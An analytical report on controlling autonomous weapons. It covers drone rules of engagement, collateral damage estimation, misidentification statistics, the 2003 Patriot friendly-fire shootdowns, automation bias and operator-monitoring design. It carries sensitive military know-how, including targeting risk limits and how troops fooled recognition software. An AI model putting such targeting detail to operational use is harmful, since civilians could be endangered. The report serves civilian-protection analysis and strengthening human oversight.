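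A better rule would stop all autonomous attacks when anyone is outside a tank. The observer would then only need to see that a person is there. Enemy crews could abuse this by posting a man beside each tank, but that would protect them only from attacks in which the drones choose the target. The company could still attack with an operator who has looked at the man and decided that he isn't surrendering. If the hatches open in the last two seconds of a dive, neither version of the rule will save the crew.

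The ambulance, a tracked vehicle on a troop carrier's chassis, arrives at 02:40, after a drone has hit a tank. Rule 83A excludes it as a target, and the pause after the strike keeps the other drones away even if their software misidentifies it as a tank. The draft handles this sequence well, and it is the most likely one because ambulances usually arrive after someone is hurt.

The harder case is an ambulance parked next to an undamaged tank before any strike. The drone might identify the tank correctly and kill the medics beside it. The observer is supposed to stop the attack on seeing a medical vehicle, but a painted red cross may not show up on a thermal camera. The rule should therefore require the observer to withhold clearance whenever they can't identify a vehicle near the target. The company will lose some attacks on tanks because of a parked lorry, which is acceptable in a city.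 The brigade should also add any medical post it knows about to the no-strike list and draw the area to exclude it.

At 03:05 the enemy starts to jam the radio link. ROE are meant to help human commanders in this situation. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a US Army reference work for military lawyers, explains that they ensure commanders' actions reflect national policy, particularly when commanders may be unable to communicate with higher authority. The drone can only follow its last instructions, which are too permissive in the draft.

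Suppose the link fails just after the drone receives a clearance. The drone may still begin a dive 30 seconds later and hit the tank eight seconds after that. A car at 10 metres a second covers 380 metres in those 38 seconds and could come from well outside the yard. Shortening the clearance to 10 seconds helps, but the drone should also need a valid clearance until the last moment it can turn away. The longest gap between the last confirmation and impact is then 12 seconds, in which the car covers 120 metres. The observer would have to keep at least that much of every approach road in view, or engineers would have to block the roads.

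The observer's camera picture may also freeze while the drones' link still works. This failure is harder to notice, because at three in the morning a frozen picture of an empty yard looks the same as a live one. The switch should cut out automatically when the picture is more than a second or two old, whatever the observer's hand is doing. That delay adds to the 12 seconds, so the observer has to watch an even longer stretch of road.

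The draft also has no instruction for what a drone does after it stops attacking. If it circles until the battery runs out, it will fall into the yard with a live warhead, and people returning to the flats may find it. The annex needs a rule requiring a drone without a link to fly to a recovery point or, if it can't get there, to disarm itself and land in a marked part of the yard.

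## Estimating the danger to civilians before release

Before signing an annex like the one for the freight yard, a commander needs a forecast of whom the attacks could hurt. Armed forces already make such forecasts, called collateral damage estimates, for ordinary strikes. The fullest public account is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015). A classified edition has since replaced it, so the 2015 text explains the method but may not match every current rule.

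### How the American method works

Analysts answer five questions. Has somebody positively identified the target? Is there anything protected within the weapon's reach? Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, achieve the aim without the harm? If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause? Is that number excessive, or more than this commander may approve?

Analysts first look for protected places on a no-strike list kept by the commander of each region. The list includes places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship, and outsiders can report others, by telephone if necessary. A place loses its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, although a hospital must first receive a warning. Since no list is complete, analysts also search images of the area. These should be no more than 90 days old, but a commander may extend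 the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change.

The analysis has up to five levels, and analysts can normally stop at the first one that gives a "low" result. At each of the first four, they take a radius from a table, draw a circle of that radius around the target and check whether it reaches anything protected.

| Level | What the analyst uses | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
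| 1 | One radius large enough for nearly any conventional American weapon | Nearly any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A radius for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | A radius for a particular warhead and fuse setting | That combination only |
| 4 | A radius for a particular warhead near a particular type of building | Usually a delayed fuse, so that the warhead explodes underground or inside the target |
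| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties | An attack within the casualty limit, sometimes only by day or only by night |

Civilians can still be hurt when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the radius ends where a person unprotected in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth, the radius depends on damage to buildings, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that civilians will take cover indoors. This assumption is reasonable after a week of shelling, but less so when a drone strikes a street at noon.

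The fifth level uses a simple formula:

Casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if the inner half of the radius touches the building and 0.25 if only the outer half does. In an invented example, a tank stops near a five-storey block that measures 100 by 50 feet and holds three people per 1,000 square feet of floor at night. If only the outer half of the radius touches the block and covers a fifth of it, or 5,000 square feet of floor, the estimate is 5 × 3 × 0.25, or 4 casualties after rounding up. If the tank drives closer, so that the radius covers 15,000 square feet and the inner half touches the block, the estimate is 15 × 3 × 1, or 45.

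Under the 2015 edition, the rules of engagement for an operation set a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. With a cutoff of 10, a commander could approve the strike that might cause 4 casualties. The other strike would need approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power.

The Pentagon dropped the cutoffs in 2018, according to a statement quoted in Defense Daily, a trade publication. In a later Defense Daily report, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that cutoffs make officials discuss in advance how much harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its process is rigorous and that it updates the method routinely. Planners may be tempted to treat every number below a cutoff as approved. But Holewinski's argument is strong for autonomous weapons, because their users have to decide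 how much harm is acceptable before launch anyway.

The accuracy of the estimates is also unclear. According to a 2018 study quoted in Defense Daily, the method "has never been calibrated with real world data". Calibrating it with such data could show that analysts overestimate the harm from some strikes and underestimate it from others.

### When the weapon chooses the target later

The method depends on knowing the target, its location and roughly when the strike will happen. Analysts must stop if nobody has positively identified the target. For the drones over the freight yard, analysts make their estimate before one in the morning, but the software may identify a tank an hour later, so the estimate is made before the identification it requires.

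This is a serious problem because misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in a footnote. In an ordinary strike, someone must confirm the target's identity before the analyst continues and again before the attack. For an autonomous weapon, the analyst would have to include the software's error rate in the forecast, but the formula has no term for it. Analysts also assume that the weapon and its guidance will work as designed.

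The estimates leave out pedestrians, people in passing cars and anyone else whose presence nobody can reasonably predict. A pilot or observer may notice such people and hold fire. In the shopping street, the estimate would omit the two customers who turn up outside the pharmacy, and the unsupervised drone wouldn't detect them.

Even before autonomous weapons, it was hard to estimate the danger to civilians from strikes on moving targets. The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem* argues that the method for estimating collateral damage suits stationary, mapped targets but is inadequate for moving or urgent ones. When time is short, aircrew and observers may make a quick spoken estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded version of the method. With an unsupervised drone, no one is watching who could make even that estimate.

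The 2015 edition exempts direct-fire guns on the ground, including tank cannon and machine guns, from the formal estimate because their main danger comes from where the rounds land rather than from the explosion. The turret on the avenue would probably be exempt, although its stray rounds could hit people in the flats.

One technique for moving targets does suit autonomous weapons. The analyst draws the radius around every building along the target's possible route, instead of around the target. A strike anywhere outside these circles gets a low estimate, so the analyst doesn't need to know where the target will be. If the permitted area includes places inside the circles, the analyst should use the estimate for the worst place and time that the orders allow. For the tank near the flats, that estimate is 45 casualties, even if most possible strikes would cause 4.

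### Few fighters in a large crowd

The next three calculations are illustrations with invented figures. They cover the dangers that the standard estimate leaves out.

Suppose a market contains 1,000 people, of whom 5 are fighters. A drone's recognition software correctly flags 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians. On average, it flags 4.75 fighters and 9.95 civilians, so about two in three of the people it flags are civilians. The software classifies most people correctly, but there are so many more civilians than fighters that a 1 percent error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections.

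| Fighters among 1,000 people | Civilians wrongly flagged | Civilian share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 91% |
| 5 | 1% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.025% | 5% |
| 500 | 1% | 1% |

If software like the clothes-sorting system that Heller cites mistook 5 percent of civilians for fighters, about nine in ten of the people it flagged in the market would be civilians. The last row shows how a test can mislead, because the same software would look almost perfect on a range where half of the people play fighters.

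A second look by the same software may not help much, because a man carrying a camera tripod will look like a man carrying a launcher in the next frame too. Requiring two matches would reduce the civilian share of those flagged from 68 to about 2 percent only if the errors were independent. Getting civilians out of the market would be more dependable. If only 50 remained, they would make up about 10 percent of those flagged, with no change to the software. The same arithmetic applies to lorries mistaken for tanks, so such a weapon is much better suited to a freight yard with no traffic than to a busy road.

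### What 300 clean trials can show

If a weapon makes no wrongful engagements in 300 independent trials, its error rate is below about 1 percent (three divided by the number of trials), with 95 percent confidence. This is because a weapon with a true error rate of 1 percent would have only a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of making no errors in 300 trials.

An error rate of 1 percent may be tolerable for a single attack, but over 100 attacks it gives a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful engagement. The limit also holds only in conditions like those of the trials, including a similar mix of real targets and objects that resemble them. If the trials included many tanks but the freight yard contains only wagons, every attack the drones make there will be wrong.

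### Delay after the last look

People can also walk into danger after the weapon has correctly identified its target. Suppose an average of six people a minute enter the danger area at random. The chance that at least one enters within *t* seconds is:

1 − e^(−*t*/10)

That gives a 39 percent chance that somebody walks in unseen within 5 seconds, and an 86 percent chance within 20. An extra 15 seconds between the last look at the street and the explosion more than doubles the risk. This favours fast weapons, since a missile that arrives 5 seconds after a careful look may be safer for pedestrians than one that waits 20 seconds for an officer's approval.

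But this risk depends only on the time between the last look and impact. If an observer takes a minute to decide but keeps watching and can stop the attack until 3 seconds before impact, the gap is 3 seconds. The chance that somebody enters unnoticed is then 26 percent, lower than for the fast missile. A force can also use machine speed to cancel attacks, by having software look for people in the last second and turn the weapon away if it finds any. It can do this without allowing the weapon to choose targets.

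On a street this busy, neither people nor software can make the risk to civilians low enough. Reducing it to 5 percent would require a gap of about half a second between the last check and impact, but the drones over the freight yard can't turn away in the last two seconds.

Real pedestrians don't arrive independently. If the same number arrive in groups of three, the chance that somebody enters within 20 seconds falls to 49 percent. The average number exposed stays the same, because each group puts three people in danger.

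### Setting limits for the freight yard

The annex allows the drones to attack at most three times, only between 01:00 and 04:00, and no closer than 150 metres to the flats. These limits can come from an estimate of the danger to civilians, though the inputs here are again invented.

Suppose the table gives the warhead a radius of 100 metres. A tank at 5 metres a second can move 10 metres towards the flats in the last two seconds of the dive, and the drone may misjudge its own position by 40 metres among tall buildings. The total is 150 metres. If every error went the wrong way at once, people standing outside the flats would still have nearly a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, so the brigade should add distance if residents are likely to come out and watch.

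In a shopping street 30 metres wide, no point is more than 15 metres from a building, so no part of the street would be in the permitted area. A commander could still ask for a casualty estimate and seek approval to accept the worst case. Without that approval, a drone with this warhead can't choose its own targets there.

The hours depend on how many people enter the yard. If an observer sees nobody enter between 01:00 and 04:00 on one night, the brigade can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one person an hour enters during those hours. As with error-free trials, the upper limit is three divided by the amount of observation, here three hours. With the clearance shortened to 10 seconds and a picture up to two seconds old, up to 14 seconds can pass between the observer's last clear view and impact. At one person an hour, the chance that somebody enters in that gap is 0.4 percent. If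 residents start fetching water at five and one person a minute crosses the yard, the chance rises to 21 percent. The count could also understate the danger if the sound of tanks drives families out of the flats and across the yard.

To set the number of attacks, the brigade can add the 0.4 percent to the 1 percent upper bound on wrongful engagements from 300 clean trials, which gives about a 1.4 percent chance that an attack goes wrong in either way. The chance that at least one attack goes wrong is 4.1 percent over three attacks and 5.4 percent over four. A brigade commander willing to accept a 5 percent risk for the night should therefore allow three.

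The law does not set the 5 percent figure, and a probability alone is not enough to judge proportionality, because killing one railway worker and hitting a bus full of people each count as one attack gone wrong. The commander also needs to know how bad each likely mistake would be and what military advantage each attack offers. The commander can still use the calculation to decide which limit to tighten. If the brigade could complete only 100 trials, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3 percent, and two attacks would exceed the accepted risk.

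### New streets, other clothes and snow

The 1 percent error rate is the least reliable number in this calculation, because it may not hold outside the trials. Recognition software learns patterns, including accidental ones, from its training images. If most of the tanks in those images stand on grass, the software may treat grass as evidence of a tank. It may then miss a tank on cobbles or mistake a tractor in a park for a tank.

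Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, define brittleness as a rapid loss of performance outside the training data, even when a person would think the change irrelevant. They also describe a less obvious form, in which developers train a system on many landscapes but repeatedly adjust it to do well in one, such as temperate Europe. The system can then do badly in a place that was in its training data but where nobody field-tested it. This failure can be hard to detect because people can't easily see what the software bases its decisions on.

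Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue from known properties of AI. Measurements of weapons or targeting software in different streets and weather would be better evidence. The best-known public figures come from two news reports. In 2021, Defense One reported that an experimental US Air Force program for finding missiles was right about 25 percent of the time when the images came from a new angle, although its confidence score was 90 percent. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time, while the Maven targeting software did so about 60 percent of the time, and about 30 percent in snow. Software has improved since then, but no comparable measurements from 2025 or 2026 seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem remains.

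The Air Force example also shows that a minimum match score offers little protection in a new place, because the software can give a high score to a wrong match.

Clothing and posture cause similar trouble. Paul Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes US Marines who got past a robot's cameras by somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box and dressing as a fir tree, because the software had learned to detect people walking. Civilians could unintentionally escape detection too when they carry mattresses, push prams or crouch behind cars. If a drone is supposed to hold fire when it detects a person, failing to recognise one is as dangerous as mistaking a lorry for a tank.

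### Urban trials and legal review

A good urban test has to cover the conditions in which the force will use the weapon. Suppose testers want day and night, dry weather, rain and snow, summer and winter clothing, and quiet and crowded streets. That makes 24 combinations. If they spread 300 trials evenly, each combination gets about 12. Twelve trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 22 percent, so the rate on a crowded street on a snowy night could be far above the overall figure of 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent for every combination would take about 7,200 trials. Testers can simulate some of these, but then they have to show that the simulated streets produce the same errors as real ones. The force could instead restrict the weapon to the few combinations that have been tested well, which would require fewer trials.

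The brigade can also rehearse in the freight yard. For three nights before the tanks arrive, it could fly the four drones with their warheads disabled and record what they would have attacked. With no tanks in the yard, every selection would be a mistake, so the rehearsal would soon show whether the drones confuse the parked wagons with tanks. A rehearsal with no false selections would prove much less about other errors. Four drones flying for three hours on each of three nights give 36 drone-hours, which supports only a rate below one false selection in 12 drone-hours. One night's operation also takes 12 drone-hours, so the drones could still make about one mistake a night, and the observer would have to stay at the switch.

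Test results also matter for the legal review of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires one to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can direct it at a specific military objective.

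Whether a drone that finds tanks on its own can be directed at military objectives depends on the streets, the traffic and the software version, whereas the legal review of a rifle depends very little on where soldiers carry it. A lawyer who has only seen the drone's results from a desert range can't honestly approve it for general use. A more useful approval would cover a named software version against two types of tank, in areas without civilian traffic, and would require new evidence when engineers change the recognition software. The commander still has to estimate the harm from each operation, because an attack with a lawful weapon can be unlawful.

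### Who is left to check in the United States

Lawyers, commanders and the senior officials who review autonomous weapons depend on testers. The Pentagon's operational test office, which evaluated the rocket-defence guns in Iraq in 2006, oversees realistic trials of major weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work. The office is still legally required to report on major weapons, but it has fewer people to examine autonomous weapons, a difficult new class.

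Offices that work on civilian harm have shrunk even more. The Intercept's *Pete Hegseth Is Gutting Pentagon Programs That Reduce Civilian Casualties* (2025) described the first cuts in April of that year. According to an annual Pentagon report (Department of War, 2026), the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had nine staff left by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon also cut its fiscal 2026 budget for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and reorganised, shrank or ended programmes at its regional commands, though some commands kept part of their staff and activities.

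In early 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the programme and all of them rejected the idea, according to current and former officials cited in ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). ProPublica also reports that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts. That doesn't prove that the cuts caused the deaths, since the government also changed how it uses force. An official told CBS News that a lower threshold for strikes and a wider choice of targets raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties.

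The Department of War (2026) still sends Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, which also updates the figures for earlier years as new information comes in. Analysts could check their forecasts against such records, although that takes staff. In August 2026, ProPublica reported that the department might restore part of the civilian-harm programme.

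## Keeping the operator's check effective during the operation

Even with limits on area, hours and number, the drones over the freight yard may pick a wrong target, so the observer at the switch is there to catch the mistake. To prevent a wrongful attack, the observer has to see evidence that it is wrong, believe that evidence over the software, and act while the weapon can still turn away. Suppose an observer manages the first step in 80 percent of cases, the second in 70 percent of those, and the third in 90 percent of what remains. The check then stops about half of the wrongful attacks (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). If a perfect camera let the observer see the evidence every time, the check would still stop only 63 percent.

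A check can also make the outcome worse. A nervous supervisor who calls off a shot at a real rocket may get people killed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of such a check involve Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units hit two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Although the crews were not fighting in city streets, they had to pick out a few enemy targets among many friendly aircraft, relying on little more than a screen.

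On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw on its display the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired.

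The computer had followed its programming. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado happened to meet them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air. (The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning a battery working apart from its headquarters, not a weapon firing by itself.)

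The crew could probably have saved the aircraft by waiting longer within the minute it had. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation concluded the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement when it fired, but the British inquiry listed those rules among the causes.

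Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the arrangement. Units left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

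The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, the American headquarters for the region. In it, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, their matching reports made them more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. In Hawley's, the second look failed because an order to get ready had also become an order to shoot, while in Central Command's it failed because it came from another Patriot battery that made the same mistake.

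### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of them did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The radars of the some 60 Patriot units deployed may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate would have led to mistakes.

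This imbalance, like the one in the crowded market, also makes a missing identification signal weak evidence that a target is hostile. The board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. If it had failed on only 1 percent of sorties (an invented figure), 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, about 45 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. A crew that gets no reply therefore needs other strong evidence before it fires.

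The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also quotes the board's advice to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

Hawley agreed about control but was more pessimistic about what operators can do. By his count, two of the 11 engagements (18 percent) by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. He traced the cause to testing and training in the years before. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified some tracks, but crew training never covered this. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted the system more, shortened training and put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews practised fixed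 drills, which prepared them to follow the computer quickly but not to question it. An Army board of inquiry found the weapon too lethal for crews with such limited training.

Monitoring is also hard in itself. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

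The Army had already met this problem in the 1991 Gulf War. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US government account, describes how Patriot computers at first directed the batteries' responses without any soldier deciding whether to fire. Batteries reacted to false targets, and stray signals came from sources such as airport radars and jammers on friendly fighters. Units later changed to a manual mode.

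Two shootdowns are poor evidence of how often crews judged correctly. According to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), which relays the work of the television reporter Robert Riggs, false missile tracks appeared on Patriot radars hundreds of times before and during the 2003 invasion. Soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones to check the tracks with other batteries. If that count is right, nearly all the false tracks passed without a launch. In some cases this was perhaps because a soldier doubted the track, but nobody seems to have published the number of such cases.

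Taking decisions away from the crew also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask, so Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of use. By luck, no more missiles came. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley still considered training too short. Similar incidents kept happening in tests that did not follow the script.

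In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) finds similar problems in other air defence accidents, including the shooting down of three airliners. Operators lose track of the situation, misunderstand a complicated system and have only seconds to act. She argues that states have made a weak human role seem acceptable by using such weapons for decades. Because her cases are all failures, they are better evidence of how the operator's check breaks down than of how often it does.

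### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In a 2004 paper on decision aids for time-critical work, the engineer and former US Navy pilot Mary Cummings wrote that once a computer has offered an answer, people tend to disregard evidence against it or never look for any. A short deadline can make this worse. She cites a flight-planning experiment in which pilots accepted poor routes that a computer had suggested. She advised against high levels of automation where conditions keep changing and the aid can't be perfectly reliable. She argued that computers should do the monotonous work while people take an active part in the decision.

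Some people who accept a wrong answer have skipped the check, but others find contrary evidence and discount it, and a few look at it without taking it in. A computer log can record that an operator opened the right picture, but not whether they noticed what was in it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants had 10 seconds to answer, or 7 in harder rounds. Most then received a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

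Participants switched 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched in about 20 percent of cases, those with a little more in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much, and more knowledge corrects this. If they are right, a half-day course on a new weapon might leave operators too trusting of it.

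The evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks. The switching rate includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate isn't always better. In the practice rounds, participants identified only 2.65 of 5 aircraft correctly, barely more than by guessing, so taking advice was often sensible. All of the participants were members of the public, and few had a very strong background in AI. The experiment is more useful for showing that people followed the AI about 2 percentage points more often when the researchers described it as extensively tested. An officer who tells operators that a drone has passed 300 trials may make them slightly less likely to question it.

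A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated the decision to attack. Volunteers judged from brief images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but the volunteers, who had seen the images themselves, reversed their decisions in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. No lives were at stake, so a real operator might be less willing to change a decision.

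Workload makes the problem worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. The pilots in the 2026 FleetScape experiment seem to have reached the same limit when they stopped following their fleet as a whole and waited for alerts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for users, but its example suggests that a force also has to change the interface.

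### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Analysts who review lists of proposed targets can be just as hurried as operators facing an incoming missile. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call. His six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the person was a man. The sources also said that an early check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time, and that officers afterwards treated its output almost as an order.

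The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of the law and of military directives. The two accounts can't both be complete. Written rules may well have required a full examination that some officers didn't carry out. Review logs could show whether this happened, but the logs aren't public.

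If the sources are right, the short review time was only part of the problem. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people marked were not militants, and that 2 of those 10 were women. Checking each person's sex would remove the 2 women and leave 8 wrong targets among 98. Spending two minutes on the same check would not catch the other 8. To catch them, an analyst would have needed evidence that the software hadn't used, or at least time to ask why it had marked each man.

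Much less is public about the American strikes on Iran that began at the end of February 2026. Press reports in March said American forces were using AI tools, including the Maven software, to help find and rank targets. That month, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed the use of AI tools and said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. There seems to be no public evidence of a strike that nobody approved. But his statement does not cover how long reviewers had, what they saw, or how many proposals they rejected. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the review was thorough or closer to what Abraham's sources describe.

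Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI doesn't always apply to another. Lavender's error rate, for instance, can't be used to predict that of the freight-yard drones. But with either system, an army can require a person to approve every attack and still get very little checking. If the report is accurate, the 20 seconds in Gaza also reflected a pace that commanders had chosen and could have changed.

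### Approval, veto and the screen

If the operator doesn't respond, a system that requires approval won't attack, but one that the operator can only veto will. A person should therefore have to approve any attack that can wait, and a veto is best kept for defence against incoming rockets. Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that mistaken attacks will be prevented, since the Tornado was destroyed after the Patriot crew decided to fire.

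An approval should also have only one meaning. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, the standby arrangement served as an approval step, though nobody had designed it as one, and the officer may have forgotten what "ready" would do in automatic mode. For a drone over a street, the operator's approval should apply to one specified target, expire within seconds, and be given with a control that does nothing else.

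The screen has to give the operator enough information to judge whether to disagree with the system. MIT Technology Review describes how Patriot displayed its computers' conclusions as icons. The icon for a missile looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. A better display would also show how strong that evidence is.

| What the screen shows | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
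| Which measurements fit the target profile and which are missing | Treating a missing reply as proof of a missile |
| Whether a second report comes from a different kind of sensor | Counting one error twice |
| The weapon's mode, and what the next order will make it do | Firing by an order to get ready |
| The age of the picture | Approving an attack on the strength of a frozen image |
| A wide view of the street as well as a close-up | Missing the customers outside the pharmacy |
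| The seconds left in which a stop will still work | Relying on a veto that has already expired |

All of this could easily crowd a small display. When time is very short, the display should prioritize the wide view and the number of seconds left, since an operator can act on them without analysis.

An interface could also show the operator the vehicle and the street and ask what is there before revealing the software's answer. This may not be enough, because Holbrook's volunteers also formed their own judgement first, and most reversed it when the robot disagreed. If the operator's first answer differs from the software's, the system should therefore hold the attack until it has been checked by a second person who doesn't know which answer came from the software. There would be no time for this during the three-second missile flight on the avenue, but for a parked troop carrier it would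 take perhaps a minute.

### Review time, shifts and simultaneous attacks

A commander can set a minimum review time by locking the approval button for, say, 12 seconds. The figure should come from trials in which operators search realistic pictures for civilians. The lock removes the incentive to hurry, because a quick answer no longer launches the attack sooner, but it can't make operators look. The lock must never apply to the button that stops an attack.

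The Tornado case suggests that crews firing in defense should also wait as long as is safe if the track may still change. When the threat is real, a crew that waits may lose the chance to fire again if the first shot misses. A battery with two interceptors available and a single doubtful track can often accept that risk, but under a mass attack it usually can't.

Experiments on radar operators in the 1940s showed that people also get worse at watching a quiet screen, often within half an hour. European airport rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images. Under the freight-yard annex, an observer holds down a switch from one until four in the morning, so the company should assign at least two people and rotate them every 20 or 30 minutes. The incoming observer needs a few minutes beside the outgoing one to learn, for instance, which lorry has been parked there all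 night, and should not take over while a drone is diving.

A force needs to keep shifts short but have the same observers return night after night, so that they stay in the job long enough to become proficient. Hawley complains that Army personnel practice moves people out of Patriot crews before they reach that point.

The cap on simultaneous attacks should depend on how many a person can stop. An observer might approve three attacks within half a minute but can't watch three streets during the last seconds before impact. If someone must watch each attack until the weapon can no longer turn away, the cap is one attack per observer, unless the targets are close enough together to watch in a single view. Software should enforce the cap, because backlogs grow quickly and an overloaded operator may not notice the overload. Attacks over the cap should lapse rather than wait in a queue, because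 the weapon may carry out queued attacks later using outdated information.

### Finding out whether the check still works

Approval rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve about 99 of 100 proposals, and a reviewer who never looks will approve all 100. Most other signs that a reviewer has stopped checking are just as ambiguous.

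| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Operators approve nearly everything | They have stopped checking | Earlier reviewers have already removed the bad proposals |
| Review times are nearly uniform | They press the button out of habit | The lock on the button sets the time, or the targets really are alike |
| Reviews get shorter during a shift | They are tired or bored | They have got to know the street |
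| Operators stop attacks only after an alert | They no longer look for themselves | The alerts come first and catch every problem |

Planted test cases can show whether an operator who approves nearly every proposal is still checking each one. Airport scanners already insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and record whether the screener reacts. A force could mix recorded scenes, some with a civilian near the target, into the proposals that operators review. An operator who approves 99 percent of the real proposals but catches the civilian in nearly all the planted scenes that include one is probably doing the job well.

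A few test cases give only a rough estimate of how often an operator catches errors. If an operator catches all of 10, the true catch rate may still be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the operator catches all of 30, the lower limit rises to about 90 percent.

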